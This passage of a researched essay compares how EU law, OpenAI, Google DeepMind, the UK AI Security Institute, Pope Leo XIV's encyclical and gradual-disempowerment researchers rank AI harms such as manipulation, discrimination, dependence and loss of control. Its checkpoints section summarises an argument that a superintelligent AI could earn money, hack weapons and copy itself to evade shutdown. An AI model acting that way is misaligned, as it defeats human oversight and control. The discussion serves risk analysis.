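Google DeepMind's new level wouldn't cover most emotional dependence either. The company treats manipulation as misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses a model against others, but a lonely person can become dependent on a chatbot without anyone planning it.

### Systemic risk in EU law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The legal term is narrower than the ordinary English phrase, which could mean any danger to society as a whole. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) quotes the Act's definition, under which the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on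 the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

The voluntary code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to meet these duties. In a statement published with the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting say they expected the rules on systemic risk to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

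Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Companies start with a broad list of possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, loss of privacy, concentrated power and damage to public mental health. They then examine the nature and causes of each risk to decide which are systemic.

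Emotional dependence could be listed as a candidate risk to public mental health. The company would then have to decide whether dependence is specific to the most advanced abilities. It could argue that it isn't, because people became deeply attached to GPT-4o and stayed attached after better models appeared. Dependence would then be excluded, though for a different reason than under OpenAI's tests. In the code, speed and irreversibility count towards calling a risk systemic but aren't required, so a slow harm can still qualify.

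If a company identifies a risk as systemic, it must estimate the probability and severity of harm, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and not release the model if the risk is above that level. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that the model has not reached. It can use other criteria for any additional risk that such levels don't suit.

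### The dispute over discrimination

The drafters included large-scale discrimination in the main list of systemic risks in their first version, published in November 2024. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, similarly treats harmful bias and discrimination as one of four categories of systemic risk in the Act. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved discrimination to a list of additional risks for companies to consider.

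Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected that companies could now treat assessing many risks to fundamental rights and democracy as voluntary. Civil-society groups made similar complaints. They could cite Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, which includes the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among possible systemic risks and describes these risks as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. For example, a model that screens applicants for thousands of employers could reject the same people everywhere, even if it were no more biased than a much weaker model.

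The argument for the change is that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A more capable model would probably be better at persuasion or at finding weaknesses in software, but it may not discriminate against women any more than an old and simple program can. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but can't override its articles, so the drafters had a reasonable legal case. Still, the change makes it easier for a company that overlooks discrimination to justify doing so.

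The final code still addresses discrimination. Companies must consider it as a possible systemic risk, and the code lists biased behaviour among the possible sources of such risk. The definition of harmful manipulation also covers exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as race or religion.

### OpenAI's second list

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in the EU and California. It covers the EU code's four compulsory risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework 13 months earlier. In its announcement of the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

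The threshold for harm is much lower in the new document. OpenAI includes risks that a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, compared with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the older framework. But the deaths must arise from "a single incident", so a chatbot that helped a terrorist kill 60 people in an afternoon would meet the condition, while one that contributed to 60 separate suicides over a year probably would not. The list of examples isn't exhaustive, so OpenAI could include the suicides, but none of its four categories clearly covers them.

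OpenAI's public summary gives three levels of danger for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological threats, and for loss of control. It gives none for manipulation and describes its approach as exploratory. This seems hard to reconcile with the EU code, which requires companies to define measurable levels for all four risks, but the fuller version that goes to EU officials may include levels for manipulation.

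OpenAI's explanation is that monitoring after release often works better against manipulation than testing beforehand. This has some merit, since a laboratory test can't reveal who will later run a propaganda campaign. Other companies also seem unsure what to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that, at the third meeting of their taskforce, the Commission and companies that signed the code discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

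### Two public bodies

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In its founding plan of November 2023, the institute had included biased outputs and psychological effects among the subjects it planned to test.

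The government only partly chose future dangers over present ones. It wanted the institute to work on biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also on fraud and child sexual abuse images, which already harm people. It selected risks by their connection to crime and national security, and bias has a weaker connection to either, however many people it affects. The institute is not a regulator, so its remit determines what it studies and which tests it can offer companies, but does not directly place duties on them.

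The International AI Safety Report 2026 by Bengio and colleagues covers both social and extreme risks without ranking them. It groups risks by how they arise. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as fake sexual images and other criminal content. Malfunctions include loss of control. A third group covers the effects of widespread use on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

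Bengio and colleagues call this third group "systemic risks", meaning risks that come from many people using AI. This is almost the opposite of the EU's legal definition, which starts from what the most advanced models can do. A company could therefore agree that dependence is a systemic risk in their sense but deny that it is one under the AI Act.

In the review's section on human autonomy, Bengio and colleagues discuss companion apps, early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough checking. The review therefore covers dependence as well as biological weapons, though dependence doesn't pass OpenAI's tests. Covering both doesn't imply that they are equally important. Reviewers can describe many risks without choosing between them, because adding a chapter doesn't require a company to delay a model.

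The lists treat three of the disputed harms as follows:

| List or review | Manipulation | Discrimination | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | removed | not tracked | not tracked |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | exploratory threshold | not tracked | not tracked |
| European Commission, 2025 | compulsory | candidate to consider | possible candidate under public mental health |
| OpenAI, 2026 | included, without published levels | not listed | not listed |
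| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | covered | left out | covered under human autonomy |

### The case for short lists

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a growing consensus on three risks: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously in dangerous ways. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Google, so the consensus is largely among companies that write the lists of risks to track. According to the report, developers use thresholds to decide when they need more tests or safeguards, and when to pause or restrict development.

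A promise is harder to evade when it sets a clear threshold. If a company promises not to release any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, outsiders can ask what test it ran and what score would have stopped the release. With a promise not to release a model that "harms society", managers could release the model while still disputing what the phrase means.

Proper tests also need time and specialists. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so testing ten more risks one after another would take about 200 business days. Separate teams could work at the same time, and many risks would need separate teams anyway, since an expert on viruses is rarely also an expert on employment discrimination. OpenAI says it set its threshold high for a related reason, so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

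Defenders of short lists can also argue that other laws cover the omitted risks. This argument is fairly good for discrimination. European law already forbids employers to reject applicants because of their sex or race, whether or not they use AI, and the AI Act's separate rules for hiring systems are due to take effect later. The argument is weaker for emotional dependence. The Act bans some manipulative AI that causes significant harm, but a chatbot can make someone dependent simply by being pleasant and always available. Lawsuits can compensate a family, but usually only after the harm has happened.

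### What measurement leaves out

The main objection to these lists is that they favour harms that are easy to measure. A harm that nobody tracks may attract little research money, so nobody develops the good test it would need to qualify for tracking. Biological threats qualify partly because companies have already paid experts to design evaluations for them.

Developers can also leave an extreme risk off their lists because it is hard to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats out of its tracked categories in April 2025, even though it thought nuclear risks were likely to be substantially more severe. The knowledge needed to build a working weapon is classified, so the company can't fully study the danger by itself. It made the subject a "research category", in which staff develop better tests before deciding whether to track it.

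That is a sensible way to handle a severe risk without a good measure, but OpenAI reserves research categories for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, and it didn't include persuasion among them. So difficulty of measurement doesn't fully explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. OpenAI also calls most of its levels for loss of control exploratory, yet it published three of them and none for manipulation.

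The EU code addresses the same problem differently. It acknowledges that companies may need to take precautions before they have enough scientific data for a complete assessment, and it allows looser criteria for additional risks that don't fit measurable levels. For example, a company could set a limit on how often its chatbot encourages a vulnerable user to avoid friends, without claiming to know how much loneliness would result.

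Small changes to the rules would produce different lists. If OpenAI dropped the measurability test, there would be a much stronger case for putting nuclear threats back on its list. If it counted deaths across a whole year instead of asking whether harm is immediate or impossible to remedy, emotional dependence might qualify, if researchers could show that it causes enough deaths. If the EU gave a model's reach as much weight as its capabilities, discrimination by a widely used model would be harder to leave out.

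OpenAI's preference for monitoring over tests before release also depends on the kind of harm. Monitoring detects damage only after it has started, and that delay is more acceptable if the damage grows slowly and people can recover. Emotional dependence seems to grow slowly, but the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues was too short to show how well people recover from it.

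## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and dehumanisation

The Catholic Church judges AI's harms by their effect on human dignity, which doesn't depend on measurement, whereas companies sometimes leave a harm off their lists because they can't measure it well. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) argues that AI threatens this dignity through "new forms of dehumanization". He doesn't explicitly rank AI's risks, but his choice of subjects is a kind of ranking. He writes about work, truth, relationships, concentrated power and war, and never mentions AGI.

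An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching. Popes used to address them mainly to bishops, but Leo XIV wrote this one for everybody, Catholic or not. Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026) puts it at 42,000 words in five chapters. The Vatican released it on 25 May. The pope had signed it ten days earlier, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Leo XIII wrote that earlier letter about wages, working conditions and trade unions during the Industrial Revolution, and some Catholics complained that these were worldly matters. Leo XIV expects AI to change society on a scale similar to the Industrial Revolution.

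Pope Leo accepts that AI brings real benefits in many fields. But he says it is not neutral, because it takes on the character of the people who design, pay for, regulate and use it.

### Five subjects and one danger

The five subjects are connected by the "technocratic paradigm", the previous pope Francis's term for the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions. Once efficiency is the only standard, society values people for what they add to it and can discard those who add little.

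Leo XIV complains that AI in the workplace often makes people keep up with machines, when designers could have made the machines suit the people. Suppose a warehouse system sets a packing time for every parcel and no manager can adjust it for a worker with a bad back. She keeps her job and her wage, so employment figures show no harm, but the system treats her as a slow machine part. The pope also condemns exploitation in the supply chain behind AI. He wants gross domestic product to stop being the main measure of prosperity, since it leaves out justice and everything that has no price.

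Leo's first concern about truth is AI answers that look objective but reflect the assumptions of whoever designed and trained the system. He criticises social media companies for exploiting their users, though he holds users partly responsible for what they spread. In another passage he warns that rulers could remove rights that seem untouchable today, after winning the apparent consent of a frightened or manipulated population. He doesn't tie that warning to AI, but steering voters with fake videos is a form of manipulation that treats them as objects rather than as people to persuade.

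Leo worries more that people will slowly lose the desire for human company than that they will mistake a chatbot for a person. A teenager who can always get sympathy from a chatbot may stop putting up with friends who are sometimes busy or cross.

Leo XIV worries about concentrated power partly because private companies control most AI, and some have more resources than many governments. He applies subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions belong at the most local level that can handle them, to argue that a few companies shouldn't decide alone how data and algorithms work for everyone else. This objection would stand even if the companies chose well, because other people would still have no say. He illustrates it with two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, everyone serves one plan that ends up dominating them, while in Jerusalem, each group rebuilds its own section of the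 ruined wall.

The pope argues that technology that lets people attack "without seeing the face of human beings" makes it easier to start killing in war. This argument applies however accurate the weapon is. Suppose an autonomous drone killed eight civilians where soldiers on the same mission would have killed ten. The drone would have caused fewer deaths, but the pope would also ask whether any person had judged that those eight people's lives could be put at risk, and who would be accountable.

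### Three meanings of dehumanisation

People use the word "dehumanisation" for at least three different things, and each needs different evidence.

The first is treating people as means or as data. A landlord does this if he rejects a tenant because of a score that neither of them can explain. An investigator can establish that it has happened by looking at the rule, the decision and whether the tenant had any chance to reply. She doesn't need to show that the tenant became depressed, or even that he would have got the flat under a fairer rule.

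The second is a change in how people see each other. Freire and colleagues raised the possibility that someone who spends hours with a machine that seems to have feelings may begin to think of other people as machine-like. This is a causal claim, so it calls for an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to a warm, humanlike chatbot or a plainly mechanical one, then ask them how much they think strangers can feel, or whether they would accept harsh treatment of call-centre staff.

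The size of any difference would matter as much as its existence. Psychologists often measure differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and by convention call 0.2 a small effect. If the humanlike chatbot lowered ratings of other people's humanity by 0.2 standard deviations, a random person who used it would give a lower rating than a random person who used the other chatbot about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect. A shift that small could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. But ratings given minutes after a conversation wouldn't show whether people treated colleagues worse a month later.

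The third meaning of dehumanisation is the loss of capacities or relationships that people value, such as the ability to write a difficult letter or the patience to keep a friend. This can happen without anyone treating the person as an object, and the person may have chosen every step. This meaning overlaps with psychological harm, and studies of loneliness and dependence on chatbots are more relevant to it than to the other two.

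Leo XIV relies mainly on the first meaning, in his passages on work, power and war. He uses the third when he warns that AI can weaken creativity and judgement or replace human company. The second plays only a small part in his argument. He fears that people will come to see themselves as projects to optimise, and treat intelligence as the measure of a person's worth. But he blames this on the worship of efficiency, which could spread among people who have never talked to a chatbot. If experiments found that humanlike machines don't change how people see one another, most of his case would be unaffected.

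### Why dignity does not fit the formula

The Vatican's department for social questions, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, describes human dignity in *Magnifica Humanitas* as "the criterion to orient technical progress". For Leo XIV, dignity comes from God and doesn't depend on ability, wealth, position or even good behaviour. Many non-religious people also believe, for other reasons, that everyone has equal worth, and most of what follows applies to their view too.

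If dignity isn't a quantity, nobody can have more of it than anyone else, and small gains for other people can't justify violating it, however many there are. A violation is also just as grave if it was unlikely to happen. The expected-harm formula allows for that last point, but it conflicts with the others when it adds harms and benefits together, because a large benefit to some people can then cancel a wrong to others.

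The choice of unit can be a problem even before anyone adds anything up. A hospital might use AI to allocate intensive-care beds and tell it to save as many years of life as possible. If there is one bed and two patients, one of whom would probably live another 40 years and the other, who has a disability, another 25, the system picks the first. Over 1,000 such choices, it would save 15,000 more years of life than always choosing the second patient, and about 7,500 more than tossing a coin, but disabled patients would never get the bed. The pope doesn't discuss this case, but he writes that we must examine the picture of the human person built into a system as well as the purpose it serves. The hospital could reply that it is measuring how much a bed would help, not how much a patient is worth, and that it has to refuse somebody. That is a serious reply, but it doesn't remove the objection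 that a disabled patient never had a chance.

The criterion also raises a question about how decisions are made. Leo XIV quotes Francis's warning that automated systems may take over decisions about jobs, credit and public services without knowing compassion or mercy. Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse 80 of every 1,000 applicants, and a well-tested program wrongly refuses 50. The program wrongly refuses 30 fewer people, but the process may be worse for everyone it refuses if none of them can explain their circumstances to a person. A bank could get most of the benefit of both by using the program and having a person hear appeals. If it can afford only fewer errors or a human hearing, the pope's criterion doesn't clearly settle which to choose, since a wrongful refusal can also be an affront to dignity.

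Risk is harder still for anyone who treats dignity as an absolute limit. Almost every act has some chance of causing a grave wrong, so a rule against all such chances would forbid driving to work. The obvious repair is a threshold. Suppose the rule forbids any decision with more than a 0.1% chance of disaster, and a company trains 20 models, each with an independent 0.05% chance. It may train every one of them. But the chance of at least one disaster is:

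1 − 0.9995²⁰ ≈ 1%

That is ten times the limit. Whether the company has broken the rule depends on whether we count 20 decisions or one programme, which seems a poor basis for judging it. So people who reject expected-harm calculations still need probabilities to decide which risks nobody may impose on others.

### What dignity still implies for priorities

Respect for dignity, like the rule about rights that Loi and colleagues defend, gives little help to a donor choosing between abuses that other people commit. Leo XIV partly fills this gap with other principles from Catholic teaching.

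One of Pope Leo XIV's principles is that social justice starts with the people who are worst off, including the poor, refugees and victims of violence. He names invasive surveillance, opaque algorithms that penalise whole groups, and the exclusion of some peoples from basic technology among AI's harms. A donor could use this principle to set priorities without estimating probabilities. It would favour exploited workers in the AI supply chain over well-paid professionals who fear for their careers, even if the professionals outnumbered them.

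The pope also asks people who make decisions about AI to consider future generations and to give up some immediate benefits for their sake, so it would be unfair to group him with those who care only about present harm. The obligation he describes doesn't depend on how many future people there will be. Some longtermist arguments, by contrast, count so many future people that their interests outweigh everything else.

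The number of people harmed still matters in this view. If an inspector can stop either a practice that degrades 50 people or an equally bad one that degrades 5,000, everyone's equal dignity is a reason to start with the larger group. But the criterion rules out degrading the 50 to help the 5,000.

A ranking by severity alone would put extinction first, and the pope would have needed to discuss it in the letter. A ranking by strength of evidence would place his concerns at different levels. For example, investigators can document bad working conditions, but it would take years of research to show that people are losing the desire for friendship. A ranking by neglectedness would probably place war and poverty lower, because many governments and charities already work on them, but it might place the particular ways AI worsens them higher.

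### Loss of control and the pace of AI

The new encyclical mentions neither AGI nor catastrophic risk, and it doesn't explicitly consider AI systems that escape human control. The omission of AGI is striking because the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, published 16 months earlier in January 2025, mentioned both AGI and catastrophic risk. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* explains that the earlier document also separated machine from human intelligence and warned against autonomous weapons.

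Leo XIV probably left out AGI because he wanted the letter to last. He writes that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and most of his arguments would hold whatever next year's models can do. This is a reasonable aim, since people still read *Rerum Novarum* after 135 years. But the encyclical expresses concern about unemployment and does not consider an economy in which machines do most paid work. In that economy, a demand that employers respect their workers would protect few people, and the Church would need to say what people without employers are owed. AI safety writers who admired the letter have argued that it should be the start of the Church's work on AI, because more capable systems will raise more urgent questions.

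Pope Leo XIV writes that developers "cultivate" AI more than they build it, and that even they have only a limited understanding of how it works. This is one of the main premises in the argument that a system might learn goals nobody intended, but he doesn't draw that conclusion. On alignment, he objects that making machines moral isn't enough unless the public can debate which morality they follow. Such debate addresses the danger that a few executives will choose everyone's values, but it doesn't help if developers can't reliably give a system any values, however openly people chose them.

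Leo also insists that a human must remain morally and legally accountable for what AI does. Accountability doesn't guarantee control, because a court can hold someone accountable for a system that nobody can stop. But it could make loss of control less likely if executives who expected to be held responsible for a disaster tested their models more carefully.

Leo's most quoted demand is to "disarm" AI. As well as keeping it out of weapons, he wants to end the race for military and commercial dominance and discredit the idea that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. At the launch he compared AI to nuclear energy, which he said must serve everyone. He adds that disarming means preventing technology from dominating humanity. The surrounding passage is about people who use technology to dominate others, though a reader worried about losing control of AI could take that sentence literally.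 Ending the race might help with both dangers, since companies and countries in a race have less time for safety tests.

Leo XIV defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" in some circumstances, because laws and institutions develop more slowly than the technology. Because this advice concerns adoption, a government could follow it by delaying AI in schools and benefits offices for five years while companies trained ever more powerful models. The 2023 pause letter instead asked for a halt to training stronger models and left existing ones in use. The pope's criticism of the race suggests he might also support slower development, but he doesn't set a limit on capabilities or call for a pause in training.

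Leo's view of machines could also mislead people about the danger. He writes that AI systems imitate human abilities without understanding what they produce. He means understanding that involves a body, feelings and relationships, so his claim is about human experience. Readers who take the word in its everyday sense may conclude that AI can't do anything that requires deep knowledge, but finding a flaw in a hospital's software, for example, doesn't require knowing what friendship means.

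### What should AI be for?

Some defenders think a pope should focus on the person. The European Conservative's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* emphasises the pope's belief that human beings aren't projects for advanced technology to fix, and that a society which wants to use AI well must hold on to human nature more tightly. Readers outside the Church have defended the letter in less religious terms. Another essay titled *Magnifica Humanitas* reads the encyclical as mainly a commentary on economic systems that use people as means, and as a reasonable call to treat people and their labour with dignity. On that reading, the pope's omission of future capabilities is not a serious fault. Some AI safety writers welcomed the letter because its moral language is familiar to people who would never respond to talk of humanity's distant future.

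In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), who had signed the pause letter, welcomes the encyclical's claim that technology is never neutral and agrees that workers too often have to adapt to machines. But he criticises the pope for not questioning the industry's central aim, which is to copy human abilities and automate human tasks. He wants developers to build AI that does what people can't, so that people can do more. For example, an electrician might use it to diagnose a fault, or a nurse to interpret symptoms. The summary printed above his essay calls for going beyond moral appeals to antitrust enforcement, rules on autonomous weapons and public investment in AI that serves people.

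The first of Acemoglu's two main reasons is that human and machine intelligence differ. People learn from a few examples and by trial and error with others, while AI models find patterns in enormous amounts of data, so he expects a machine that mimics people to do worse than one that complements them. This is the weaker reason, because a machine can replace people without imitating them, as a dishwasher does, and an employer may automate a job whenever the result is good enough and cheaper. If AI models keep improving at tasks that once seemed distinctively human, the technical case for complementing people will weaken further, and the case will have to rest on what work does for those who have it.

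Acemoglu's second reason is that four decades of digital automation concentrated the gains at the top, removed many middle-skill jobs and produced disappointing productivity growth. He offers this history in reply to optimists who say automation can benefit everyone if governments redistribute the gains. He adds that for billions of people in poorer countries, a decent job is the only reliable way out of poverty. Past failures don't prove that redistribution must fail again, but they put the burden of proof on those who promise it. Unlike the pope's letter, Acemoglu also offers a priority that a government could act on, by changing which research it funds.

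Complementing workers wouldn't by itself satisfy the pope's criterion, though. The warehouse system that sets packing times depends on a worker to pack, and together they may pack more parcels than either could alone. An economist could say the system complements her, but she would still have no way to tell it about a problem with her back.

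## Gradual disempowerment and harms that accumulate

A warehouse worker who can't tell a scheduling system about her bad back has lost a little control over her working life. Some researchers argue that many small losses like hers could add up until humanity permanently lost control of its future, which would be an existential catastrophe. If they are right, the work of reducing social harms partly overlaps with the work of reducing existential risk, because preventing some of those harms would also help prevent the catastrophe.

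*Gradual Disempowerment*, published by Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, is the best-known version of this argument. It starts from the reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. Its scenario doesn't require any AI system to deceive its developers or seize power.

### Why institutions serve people

Companies pay wages because they need workers. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight in armies, and they find it hard to rule a population that refuses to cooperate. Customs and ideas last only if people keep passing them on, which limits how far a culture can drift from what people can live with. None of this depends on kindness, since even an employer who cares nothing for his staff has to pay them enough to stay.

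AI could weaken each of these reasons as it overtakes human experts at one task after another. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, it produces large amounts of material that change how ideas spread and may exploit people's psychological weaknesses. In politics, it takes over administration, and the state runs effectively but gives citizens little say.

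People now use their influence in one area to repair damage in another. For example, voters can make a government tax companies that replace workers with AI, and workers can strike against a government that ignores voters. Losing influence in any area weakens these remedies. Voters may struggle to agree on a demand if persuasive AI writes most of what they read, and workers can't use a strike as a threat if nobody needs their labor.

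Competition could keep the process going even if nobody wanted the result. A company that pays managers to make decisions may lose customers to one that lets AI make them faster. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar pressure inside public institutions. Policy myopia means focusing on conspicuous but minor problems and neglecting important, less visible ones. The paper argues that once AI systems allocate resources this way, human deliberation looks like an expensive delay, so institutions have a reason to remove it. It calls policy myopia the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment. That seems too strong, since a company can replace its staff to save money regardless of which problems the government focuses on.

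Kulveit and colleagues also argue that it isn't enough to make each AI system do what its developers intend. A system that does exactly what they intend can still replace a worker, who then loses some influence along with the job.

### From automation to political weakness

As machines do more of the work, a smaller share of national income could go to wages. The government would then get less of its revenue from taxes on workers and have less reason to listen to them.

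Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, such as profits, at 20%. The table compares its economy before automation with two possible economies afterwards.

| | Before | After, with lower wages | After, with higher wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | $1,000 billion | $2,000 billion | $4,000 billion |
| Share paid as wages | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Total wages | $600 billion | $400 billion | $800 billion |
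| Tax from wages | $180 billion | $120 billion | $240 billion |
| Tax from capital | $80 billion | $320 billion | $640 billion |
| Wages' share of tax revenue | 69% | 27% | 27% |

In the last column, workers earn a third more than before, but their share of government revenue has fallen as much as in the column where wages dropped. So people could become richer while losing bargaining power.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) suggests that this combination is realistic. It estimates that workers' share of income is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it examines, so a technology that lowered the share would raise pay. The result assumes competitive markets and may not hold if the share falls because powerful companies keep more for themselves. The paper also warns that if workers own little of the capital, the political effects could destabilise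 democratic governments.

The argument is weakest where it links taxes to political power. States that depend on oil revenue are the closest precedent, and many of them are undemocratic. But Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. People would be in more danger if AI also replaced the officials, police and soldiers whose loyalty a dictator needs.

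*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a chain of events that also begins with displaced workers but ends with people who can't afford to survive. It argues that much of the remedy would have to come "downstream", from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A guaranteed income could prevent that outcome, but it wouldn't restore the workers' influence, and a government that no longer needed them could later cut the payments.

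### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk involves a sudden, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

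Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and homes are full of insecure connected devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

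Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, whereas in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, it keeps running but stops serving people. The two dangers need different remedies. Backup power supplies might prevent the blackouts in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but they wouldn't stop officials from handing more and more decisions to AI.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread fast, but most economies recovered, so it isn't evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

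Her scenario also depends on an enormous cyberattack, which people who put the risks of growing capabilities first already fear. It therefore makes a better case that social harms could worsen such an attack than that they could cause a catastrophe by themselves.

This weaker claim is close to the one in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, a 2022 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen. They take the idea of an existential risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. Such a factor may not be an existential risk itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a great-power war, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

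Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several such routes from existing kinds of AI. Social media recommendation systems can spread false claims about vaccines, which would make a deadlier pandemic harder to contain. Rivalry over AI could lead countries to neglect safety, or raise the chance of a nuclear first strike. Surveillance is a more direct route because it could help a repressive global regime last indefinitely, which would itself be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition.

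The value of reducing a risk factor depends on how much it changes the probability of catastrophe. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction this century, and distrust of health authorities raises that to 0.11%. With 8 billion people alive, removing the distrust would save, on average:

(0.0011 − 0.0010) × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 lives

That would rank distrust above many better-documented harms. But if distrust raised the probability by only a hundredth as much, the figure would be 8,000 lives. Nobody has measured which estimate is closer to the truth.

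### The checkpoints argument

Many critics of existential risk argue that people would have to miss a long series of chances to prevent a disaster. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and reconstruct it for superintelligence:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include whether to build it, give it control over the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and shut it down if it becomes dangerous.
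3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, advised "don't build one" when he considered an all-powerful, malevolent computer.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection. A superintelligent system could earn its own money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and make backup copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. Deciding not to build it is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. New abilities are hard to predict, and companies competing for profit have a reason to play down the risks. None of the leading AI labs joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

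The checkpoints argument is in some ways stronger against gradual disempowerment. People wouldn't face a single opponent that could outwit them, and every budget, election and labour contract would be a chance to change course. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerged. By contrast, an AI takeover, or a coup by people using AI, might become apparent only when it was too late.

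But a chance to act is useful only if people recognise it and take it. No single decision to automate an office looks like the one to refuse, and a company or country that refuses may bear the losses alone. Switching the systems off could also become very harmful once hospitals and power companies rely on them, even if the systems never resist.

The number of checkpoints therefore matters less than whether missing one makes the next harder. Suppose there are five, and people have an independent 50% chance of changing course at each. The chance that they miss all five is:

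0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

If each miss instead lowers the next chance by ten percentage points, from 50% to 40% and so on, it becomes:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 15%

The numbers are invented, but the difference between them illustrates the main disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues expect each loss of human influence to make the next more likely, while their critics expect early losses to provoke a response.

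### Would people resist?

One of those critics, Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows the process. In his view, they treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups.

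His criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account governments respond by increasing it. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it.

The historical examples also support both sides. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts from them. A strike is most effective before automation succeeds, so people who wait to resist until the harm is obvious may have already lost their best means of resisting.

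Differences between countries are a better reason to doubt that a loss of control would be worldwide and permanent. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and social security to absorb some of the shock of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party to keep tight control over how AI spreads. If one country handed too much to AI, others could learn from its mistake. These differences would offer less protection if economic or military competition pushed all countries in the same direction. A ruling party's control over AI also doesn't give citizens control over it.

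Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". People whose livelihoods depend on AI companies might form one political bloc, and people who had lost work or autonomy might form another. This would disprove the idea that people will lose power gradually, but a violent conflict between the blocs could also do great harm.

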